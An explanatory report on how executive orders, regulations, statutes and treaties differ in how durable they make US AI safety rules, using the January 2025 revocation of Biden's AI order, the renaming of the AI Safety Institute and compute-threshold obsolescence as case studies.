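# Executive orders, statutes and treaties: how durable each makes an AI safety rule

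## What executive orders, statutes and treaties are, and how a rule can end

A legal instrument is the form in which a government makes a rule. In the United States, a rule on artificial intelligence can be an order from the president, a regulation from an agency, a statute from Congress or an agreement with other countries. States and companies can also make public promises that have no legal force. The choice of instrument determines who has to agree to create the rule and who has to agree to end it. President Joe Biden issued an order on AI in 2023 without a vote in Congress, and President Donald Trump revoked it the same way in January 2025.

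The AI safety rules discussed here require developers to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release, report serious incidents to a government, or keep development within limits. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Three bills before Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

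Seven instruments matter for such rules. The table gives the position in US law.

| Instrument | What it is | Who must agree to make it | Who must agree to end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | A president's written directive to the executive branch | The president | The same president or any later one |
| Regulation | An agency's binding rule, under a power that a statute grants | The agency, usually after public notice and comment | The agency, usually by the same procedure; or Congress |
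| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | House, Senate and president, or two thirds of both chambers over a veto | The same |
| Article II treaty | A binding agreement with other states that the Senate approves | The other states, the president and two thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A binding agreement that both chambers approve by ordinary majorities | The other states, the president, House and Senate | In dispute; presidents claim the power unless a statute limits it |
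| Sole executive agreement | A binding agreement that rests on the president's own constitutional powers | The other states and the president | The president |
| Political commitment | A public promise by states or companies, with no legal force | Whoever makes the promise | Whoever made it |

### Orders, regulations and statutes

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the executive order, though it is generally accepted that presidents may issue one. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Most orders direct officials and affect private firms only indirectly. Under a procedure that President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the White House budget office circulates a draft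 to interested agencies, Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the president signs it. There is no legal penalty for skipping this procedure, and presidents have skipped it for important orders.

An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the power to do so changes or revokes it. A sitting president can do that for any reason and "without delay". In an example from Richards, George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors in April 1992 to post a notice telling workers that nobody could make them join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within a month of an inauguration. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on delegated power, but it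 needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. One count that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of orders.

A statute is harder to end than an executive order because repealing it takes the same steps as enacting it. Both chambers must pass the repeal, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. For that reason, Congress sometimes codifies executive actions, which means writing them into statute. It codified a series of orders that imposed sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to lift those sanctions now has to meet the conditions in the statute.

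Regulations fall between executive orders and statutes in durability. An agency can write one only if a statute gives it the power, and it generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Undoing a regulation generally takes the same steps. Bowers and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* that when an agency reverses itself, courts look for a new policy that fits the statute and has "good reasons" behind it. The agency must also address earlier factual findings that point the other way and people's reliance on the old rule. Courts typically treat a delay to a published rule's start date as an amendment, so an agency cannot easily postpone a rule while it works on a repeal.

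An agency repealing a regulation can skip public comment for "good cause", although judges treat this as something close to an emergency procedure and check its use carefully, according to *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Congress has a faster route under the Congressional Review Act. It can pass a joint resolution that cancels a regulation and bars the agency from issuing one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. Agency guidance, which tells firms how an agency reads the law, has much less protection. A new administration can usually withdraw it without notice or comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*.

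In the European Union, "regulation" can also mean a law passed by the legislature. The EU's AI Act is a regulation in this sense, so it belongs with the statutes for questions of durability.

### Two meanings of "treaty"

Article 2 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Treaty Series, 1980) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. The same article lets countries use the word differently in their own law. In US constitutional usage, "treaty" normally means only an agreement made under Article II of the Constitution, with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, was a treaty in international law but not in the US constitutional sense. It is safer to call the US form an "Article II treaty" and use "treaty" alone for the wider meaning.

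According to estimates in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a report for Congress, executive agreements make up more than 90 percent of US international agreements. All binding forms of agreement commit the United States equally under international law, but under US law they differ in who must approve them.

The president's officials negotiate an Article II treaty, the Senate consents to it, often with conditions, and the president ratifies it. The Constitution has no clause on how to leave a treaty. Congress and the president shared that decision in the nineteenth century, but presidents came to make it alone during the twentieth. Members of Congress sued when President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding who holds the power. Justice Department lawyers argued in 2020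 that Congress cannot even require a president to give it advance notice of withdrawal. Their opinion binds only the executive branch, and no court has settled the question.

A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress can approve the text after negotiation, as it did with the North American trade agreement, or authorize a class of agreements beforehand. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* describes the second method as much more common. Exit depends partly on the approving statute. The 1948 act under which the United States joined the World Health Organization reserved the right to leave on one year's notice. The Trump administration announced a withdrawal in 2020, Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before the year was up, and Trump gave fresh notice in 2025. Where the statute has no exit terms, the Justice Department believes the president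 may withdraw alone. Some legal scholars disagree, at least for trade agreements, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over commerce.

A president who can make a sole executive agreement alone can also end it alone. These agreements also have less force in domestic law, because courts have ranked them below conflicting federal statutes on matters the Constitution assigns to Congress. Mulligan lists another type of executive agreement, which is made under authority from an earlier Article II treaty.

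These agreements do not necessarily bind companies. Many treaty provisions have no force in US courts until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. For example, federal prosecutors used the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. A treaty that limited the training of AI models would probably need a similar statute before a US court could enforce it against a developer.

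Political commitments have no legal force, though they can carry weight. One example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises on borders, human rights and cooperation. AI companies have made similar nonbinding commitments about transparency. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups told Senate leaders that such pledges are "ultimately only voluntary" and go only as far as the companies allow (ARI 2026).

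### How a rule ends, in law and in practice

Repeal and revocation get most of the attention, but a rule can end or stop working in at least nine ways:

- Revocation: a president or an agency cancels a rule of the executive's own making.
- Repeal: a legislature passes a new statute that cancels the rule. The target can be very old. In 2005 Congress did away with an executive order of 1912 that had created a naval petroleum reserve.
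- Amendment: the text changes, and a rule can lose most of its substance this way while keeping its name. States can amend a treaty by agreement, but under the default rules in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* the change does not bind a party that stays out of it.
- Expiry: a sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms between the United States and the Soviet Union was a five-year stopgap from the start.
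- Withdrawal: one state leaves a treaty. Most treaties have their own exit terms, as Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, observes. For a treaty without them, the Vienna Convention allows exit only if the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice.
- Override by a higher law: federal law displaces conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption, and the Constitution displaces everything else. Inside the United States a later statute also beats an earlier treaty of equal rank, although the country still owes the other parties what it promised.
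- A court ruling: judges find that the rule's maker lacked the power to make it. The Supreme Court struck down part of a statute on passports in 2015 because it intruded on the president's sole power to recognize foreign governments.
- Non-enforcement: the responsible agency stops checking whether anyone complies, or stops penalizing those who do not.
- Loss of funds: the legislature refuses the money. Between 1997 and 2009 twelve appropriations acts barred spending on a legal unit under an order that Franklin Roosevelt had issued in 1943.

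Non-enforcement and loss of funds leave a rule's text unchanged, so the date it formally ends can be a poor guide to how long it mattered. Formal durability is how long a rule stays legally in force, and effective durability is how long it keeps changing what companies and agencies do. A statute on incident reports could stay in force for decades but have very little effective durability if the office that should read the reports has no staff.

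A rule's effects can also outlast the rule. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also told agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies they had adopted to carry those orders out. Evidently, revoking an order does not by itself undo everything officials have done under it. Companies may also keep testing after the duty to test ends if they have already paid for the staff and tools.

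### Veto players and the two costs

Political scientists describe how hard a rule is to change in terms of veto players, which *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines as people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Suppose a rule requires AI developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency. If the rule is in an executive order, the president alone can end it. If it is in a statute, repeal requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president's veto.

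Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart. A statute on AI is therefore more durable under divided government than when one party that firmly opposes it holds the White House and both chambers of Congress.

Veto players also protect a rule's text better than its operation. A president who dislikes a reporting statute can let enforcement slacken without a vote in Congress. Veto players can even weaken a rule when the agency responsible for it depends on a fresh appropriation each year. Both chambers must approve the money, so one of them may be able to undermine the rule by withholding funds, without repealing it.

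The people who can block a rule's repeal can usually also block its adoption, so a rule that is better protected against repeal is usually harder to adopt. That difficulty has two parts. Time to adoption is the period between a proposal and the day the rule binds anyone. Political support needed is how many veto players must agree and by what majorities. An executive order takes little time and support, while an Article II treaty can take a great deal of both. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and the United States did not ratify it until 1988.

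Of these instruments, the Article II treaty has the largest gap between how hard it is to join and how hard it is to leave. Joining requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but under present practice a president can withdraw alone. Nyarko found that Article II treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements as a group, although the number of actors who can block withdrawal would suggest that they last no longer than sole executive agreements. Nyarko attributes their durability to the political difficulty of winning the Senate's consent, which makes a treaty a sign of stronger commitment.

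## What the January 2025 revocation of the US AI order removed and what survived

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it 448 days later, on January 20, 2025, the day of the inauguration. The order directed more than 50 agencies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By January 2025 the agencies had turned much of it into a survey, memos, technical guidelines and a proposed regulation. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel all of these. The fate of each depended on its legal form and on whether the new administration wanted it.

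### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked the AI order in section 2(ggg) of a long list of rescissions (Federal Register, 2025), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The list's opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump later put the list's total at 78 orders and memoranda. He had promised to repeal the AI order during the campaign, as Frazier (2025) noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* the day after the revocation.

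Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked Executive Order 14110. The notes to the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, give the revoking provision as section 2(ggg). Some guides, including the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an anonymous online guide, instead credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Trump did too in December 2025, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The mistake is understandable, because the opening section of Order 14179 says it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But no later section revokes anything, and section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

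Order 14148 revoked Biden's 2023 AI order. Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), dealt mainly with what agencies had already done under Biden's order. Trump directed three White House advisers to immediately review every policy, directive, regulation and other action taken under the 2023 order and identify any that conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The responsible agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Until those changes were final, agencies had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos and the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

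The review had to be "consistent with applicable law", so it could undo guidance much faster than it could undo final regulations. The table shows what happened to the main results of the 2023 order and to a separate AI order that Biden signed in January 2025.

| Item | Legal form | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty for large training runs and computing clusters | President's instruction, using powers in a statute | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
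| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed regulation | Never took effect |
| Requirements for the government's own AI | Budget office memos | New memos replaced them in April 2025 |
| Technical guidelines for developers | Voluntary guidance | Neither January order withdrew them |
| AI Safety Institute | Office inside the Commerce Department | New name and mission in June 2025 |
| Biden's order on AI data centers | Separate executive order | Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
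| Biden's national security memorandum on AI | Presidential memorandum | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |

### The reporting duty

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), was its most demanding provision for private companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents collect information from industry for national defense. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

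Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws in a model. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, these requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

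Commerce met the deadline by sending a one-off mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. A regulation it proposed that September in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

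Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that Commerce would have responded to each notification by sending the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. AI companies already shared some safety information voluntarily, choosing what to share and when. Under the proposed rule, Commerce would have chosen the questions, and companies that did not comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties. Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them.

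The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Commerce had not finished it when Biden left office. The Congressional Research Service describes the order's reporting requirements as "no longer in force" after the revocation, and Commerce did not have to do anything further to end them.

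The legal authority behind the reporting duty survived the revocation, at least at first. Commerce had relied on the Defense Production Act and on Executive Order 13603, an older order that delegated the president's powers under the act. Trump's list of revoked orders did not include Executive Order 13603. Commerce could probably have sent companies another survey in February 2025 if its new leaders had wanted one, but they were no longer instructed to do so.

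A court might also have ended the duty. At a 2024 U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina called this use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. The member also objected that the new powers had no natural end, because AI is not a temporary emergency. Bullock thought the legal argument weak, because the act defines national defense very broadly and presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California in an energy crisis. A lawsuit would probably have had to come from a company subject to the reporting duty, and none seemed eager to sue. Anthropic and OpenAI did not object to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted limits on what Commerce could collect and how it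 could use the answers.

The revocation ended the reporting duty just as companies were starting to release models above its main threshold of 10^26 operations. That threshold was reportedly above the computing power used to train any model in use when Biden signed the order. The Congressional Research Service cites a May 2025 analysis in which only one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed it. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, about a month after the revocation. Commerce may have learned something about models of this size earlier, because the duty also covered planned training runs. Had the duty continued, the reports would probably have become more useful every year.

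A final regulation would have been harder to cancel, but it might not have kept the reports coming. Biden's Commerce Department did finish another AI regulation in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. In May 2025 the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had just concluded that the press release was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. A final reporting rule could similarly have remained in effect while nobody collected the reports. A later administration could then have resumed enforcing it without writing a new one.

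### Government memos and technical guidance

Biden's budget office had issued two memos under the order, M-24-10 on how agencies should govern their own use of AI and M-24-18 on how they should buy it. An early assessment, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, ranked M-24-10 among the order's most important results. Trump's budget office replaced both memos in April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22. In M-25-21, the office tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to put risk management practices in place and prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

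The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so the office could not withdraw the old memos without replacing them. The later Advancing American AI Act added topics for the guidance to cover and required most agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. Agencies had reported more than 1,990 current and planned uses by January 23, 2025. The administration could rewrite the guidance within the limits of those statutes, but it could not end the guidance and inventories altogether without a vote in Congress.

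The inventory also depends on an older executive order. The federal *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases the duty to report on the Advancing American AI Act, M-25-21 and Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020. Biden left that order in place throughout his term, so at least one AI order has survived a president of the other party.

Agencies could withdraw guidance much faster when no statute required it. The AI Governance Handbook records that two federal bodies policing employment discrimination withdrew their AI guidance in January 2025.

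The technical guidelines written under the order were voluntary, so Trump had no duty to lift and companies could keep using them after the revocation. Biden had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidance on generative AI, secure software development and red-team testing. NIST published the guides on generative AI and secure software in July 2024. They supplement documents older than the order, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which Congress had requested in a 2020 statute. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from that framework.

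### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Revoking the order did not close the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up separately inside NIST. The Institute dated from November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, and Frazier describes it as "created in the wake of" the order. Biden assigned work to NIST and the Commerce Department in the order's sections on safety standards and reporting, but did not mention an institute there. Trump did not mention the Institute in Order 14179 either, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted at the time that its future was unclear.

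On June 3, 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The change required no vote in Congress, executive order or public comment.

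Much of the practical work carried over. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Institute had already been working this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the test results.

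Other parts of the mission were new. Lutnick wanted CAISI to assess the AI systems of US adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in them, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. According to Frazier, Biden's officials had intended the Institute to keep leading models from posing excessive risks to society, and Lutnick's list contains nothing that broad.

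Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change a continuation of the Institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Carson's group campaigns for AI safeguards and had an interest in presenting the change as continuity. Carvao (2025) saw a continued commitment to standards, but with the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation". It seems that the testing continued, as Carson suggested, but its purpose shifted, as Carvao argued. The Commerce Department set both the old mission and the new one, so a later secretary could change the mission again unless Congress passes one of the bills to codify CAISI.

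Britain made a similar change first. Its government had also launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the technology department and without a statute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it would run with the interior ministry.

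Britain's institute lost the word "safety" without any order being revoked, under a Labour government that had been in office for seven months and had inherited the institute from the Conservatives. So the American institute might well have lost the word even if Biden's order had stayed in force. Both governments kept the testing of dangerous capabilities and moved their institute's purpose toward security, and neither needed its legislature's approval. Only the American institute was also given the task of resisting foreign regulation.

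### Biden's other AI directives

Biden had issued two more presidential directives on AI, and Trump revoked neither on his first day. One was Executive Order 14141, on infrastructure for AI, which was six days old. Frazier suggested that Trump left it in place because it would help the AI industry grow. Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, but his new order, on faster permits for data centers, kept the goal of building them quickly.

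The other directive was National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, which covered AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Biden had called for it in the 2023 order, but it was a separate document, so the revocation left it in force. Trump's first-day order required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The AI memorandum nevertheless stayed in force for another 501 days, longer than the 2023 order had lasted, until Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

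In January 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that Trump might keep much of the memorandum, because Biden's officials had designed it to speed up the use of AI in national security. In 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* called it "an outdated document that burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The replacement still requires testing and says AI systems must be reliable, robust and controllable. It also requires agencies to respect civil liberties, but the privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that it gives them little information on how to do so.

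### Did the order fail because it was an order?

Trump could revoke Biden's AI order quickly because he needed no votes, no public comment and no stated reason specific to AI. By June 2026, less than halfway through his term, he had also ended the data center order and the security memorandum, the other two of Biden's three main AI directives. The inventory of government AI uses, which Congress had put in a statute, continued throughout.

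Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on his first day in office because he had campaigned against it in the 2024 election. Its legal form made it easy to revoke, but he could have revoked the data center order just as easily that day, and Biden could have revoked Trump's 2020 order at any time in four years. The Diffusion Rule also shows that legal form is not the only factor, since it was a final regulation and Commerce stopped enforcing it with a press release. This one case cannot show how long orders usually last, which would take studies of many orders.

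### Was little lost?

In the week of the revocation, the Council on Foreign Relations judged that repeal had "little substantive impact" because agencies had "essentially completed" the order's tasks. There are two other reasons to think repeal changed little: much of the order was voluntary for companies or applied only to the government, and both parties wanted parts of it.

Revoking the order changed little for one-off tasks that were already finished, such as writing a guide that NIST had since published. It had more effect on duties that were meant to continue. Biden's order called for the companies' reports "on an ongoing basis" and required agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors at least once a year. After the revocation, the order no longer required an agency that had completed one assessment to do the next.

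Most of the order did not bind companies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying mainly to the government. Counting provisions is misleading, though, because the reporting duty mattered far more to the oversight of frontier models than most of the other hundred or so actions.

Support from both parties probably helped the testing work survive. A House task force led by a Republican and a Democrat made 89 recommendations in December 2024. Many of them match Trump's AI action plan, including one to advance AI evaluations, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026). In June 2026 Trump signed an order with some tasks similar to those in Biden's, on a voluntary basis. But the agreement between the parties covered testing that companies could decline, whereas compulsory reporting had drawn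 strong opposition from the start.

The January 2025 revocation immediately ended the duties that depended on the president's instruction. The most important was the duty of frontier AI developers to report their safety tests to the government, which no other federal rule required. Most of the order's other products either had a separate basis in a statute or a department's own powers, or were voluntary for companies. The revocation therefore did fairly little to stop agencies from keeping track of their own AI. But this outside support did more to keep the work going than to preserve its content, since within five months the new administration had rewritten the memos on agencies' use of AI and changed the AI Safety Institute's mission.

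## Deciding how hard an AI safety rule should be to reverse

The reporting duty in Biden's order ended on the day the presidency changed hands, so supporters of such a duty will want the next one to be harder to end. But the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that number was a guess about which models would be dangerous. A statute that kept the same threshold for twenty years might also have worked badly. A rule-maker therefore has to decide how hard a rule should be to reverse before choosing an executive order, a statute or a treaty, and the answer can differ for different parts of the rule.

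Lawyers call a law entrenched when it is protected against change. Entrenchment makes law more predictable, which helps people plan, but it also obstructs later majorities who want to change the law, as Gilbert notes in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (2019).

### The case for durability

A government's promise is credible if people expect the government to keep it even when breaking it would benefit the government. The best-known study of how governments achieve this, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), asks why lenders came to trust the English government after 1688. Before then, they had good reason not to. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. He paid the interest when it was due but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

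In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Because Parliament represented people with wealth, lenders had in effect gained a veto player on their side. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent by the 1730s.

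A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this reason fails when a war threatens his survival, because he then values money now more than good credit later. Rulers often defaulted at such times. An AI safety rule could fail in a similar way. A government has almost no reason to drop a limit on AI training until one of its own companies is about to exceed it, which is when the pressure to drop it is greatest.

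Congress has had this trouble with its own budget. In 2011 it passed a statute capping annual discretionary spending for the next ten years. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran 2018) recounts how Congress then loosened the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018, each time for two years of budgets. It could do so by passing another statute whenever it found the caps too tight.

How long companies expect a rule to last affects how they comply with it. Suppose a developer can meet a testing duty either by paying outside testers $10 million a year or by building a laboratory for $25 million and running it for $2 million a year. The laboratory saves $8 million a year, so it pays for itself in just over three years. If the rule has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, it will last ten years on average, and the laboratory is a good investment. If the same rule, with the same penalties,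 has a 40 percent chance of ending each year, it will last two and a half years on average, and the developer does better to hire outside testers and wait.

Debt is an imperfect guide to regulation. A lender wants the government to keep its promise, while a regulated company often hopes the government will drop the rule. That can change once the company has built the laboratory, because repeal would then spare its competitors a cost it has already paid. The English evidence also has limits. Lenders still charged 14 percent several years after the revolution, so they evidently took time to trust the new arrangement. Quinn, in *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, accepts that the government's promises became more credible but considers broader claims about the revolution's economic effects more contentious.

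Rival governments face a choice much like the lenders'. A country that limits its own AI companies because a rival has done the same will fall behind if the rival drops its limit first. It will want to know who can end the rival's limit and how quickly, and it will get little reassurance from a limit that one official can cancel in an afternoon.

### The case for reversibility

Rules on new technology usually regulate something measurable as a proxy for what lawmakers care about. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but police can enforce it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how such proxies fail when the technology changes or when lawmakers misunderstood it from the start. The rule can then be overinclusive,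 covering things it was never meant to cover, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover.

Some of the institute's examples went wrong very quickly:

- In 1992 Congress put royalties on digital music recorders, expecting digital tape to become standard in American homes. The statute excluded recordings stored on computer drives. A court held that an early MP3 player was therefore exempt, and the law was obsolete in less than six years.
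- In 2011 Nevada passed the first US statute on driverless cars. Its definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.
- In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that came down before completing a full orbit. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that covered it until 1979.

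The closest precedent for AI is the US control on exports of supercomputers, meant to keep them from foreign weapons designers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up. Officials raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure. But by the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold of this kind could have worked. The government still kept the measure for nearly seven more years, until 2006.

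### How a training-compute threshold goes stale

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models partly by the computing used to train them. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in the "systemic risk" tier, as Tech Jack Solutions explains, and its developer has extra duties. Thresholds like this are easy to check, and a developer can tell before training starts whether a model will exceed one. But they become a worse measure of risk as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve.

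In an older example cited by the Institute for Law & AI, training a simple image-recognition model to a given accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. If the price of computing halved every two years, cheaper hardware explains a factor of four, and better methods explain the remaining factor of about 50. If methods for training large models improved at the same rate, which they may not have, a developer who needed 10^25 operations to reach some dangerous capability would need about 1.4 × 10^24 two years later and 2 × 10^23 after four years. Both figures are far below the threshold.

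Meanwhile, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost a quarter as much after four years. More companies could afford one, so the same threshold would cover many ordinary models while still missing dangerous ones.

These two errors call for opposite corrections. As methods improve, the threshold should come down if its purpose is to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, but go up if its purpose is to cover only the few most capable models. Nobody can update the number sensibly without knowing which purpose the legislature had in mind. The institute recommends writing the purpose into the rule, partly so that courts can use it to interpret the technical terms, but concedes that there is little evidence on how well such clauses work.

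### Can one legislature bind the next?

To protect a rule as strongly as possible, a legislature could try to forbid future legislatures from repealing it. The Supreme Court treats it as an axiom that a legislature cannot bind its successors in this way. Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that the axiom has no good basis and that courts and scholars should abandon it.

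The model statute has two parts, which are easy to adapt to AI. The first might require developers to report serious incidents. The second would let Congress repeal either part only by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The second part must also apply to itself, because otherwise a simple majority could repeal it and then the reporting duty.

Posner and Vermeule give several reasons why a legislature might want the power to entrench a statute. The main one is that it could make credible commitments to companies and foreign countries, as well as to creditors. Entrenchment can also take a divisive question off the agenda. They add that every statute burdens later majorities to some degree, and illustrate this with a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It could ban bicycles and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, or it could replace the concrete paths with gravel.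 Either choice would obstruct a later majority that wants to cycle there, but nobody thinks replacing the paths is unconstitutional.

One reply is that an entrenched statute amounts to a constitutional amendment passed without the amendment procedure. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who pioneered this argument. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute differs in kind from an amendment, because it could not override anything in the Constitution and an amendment could still undo it.

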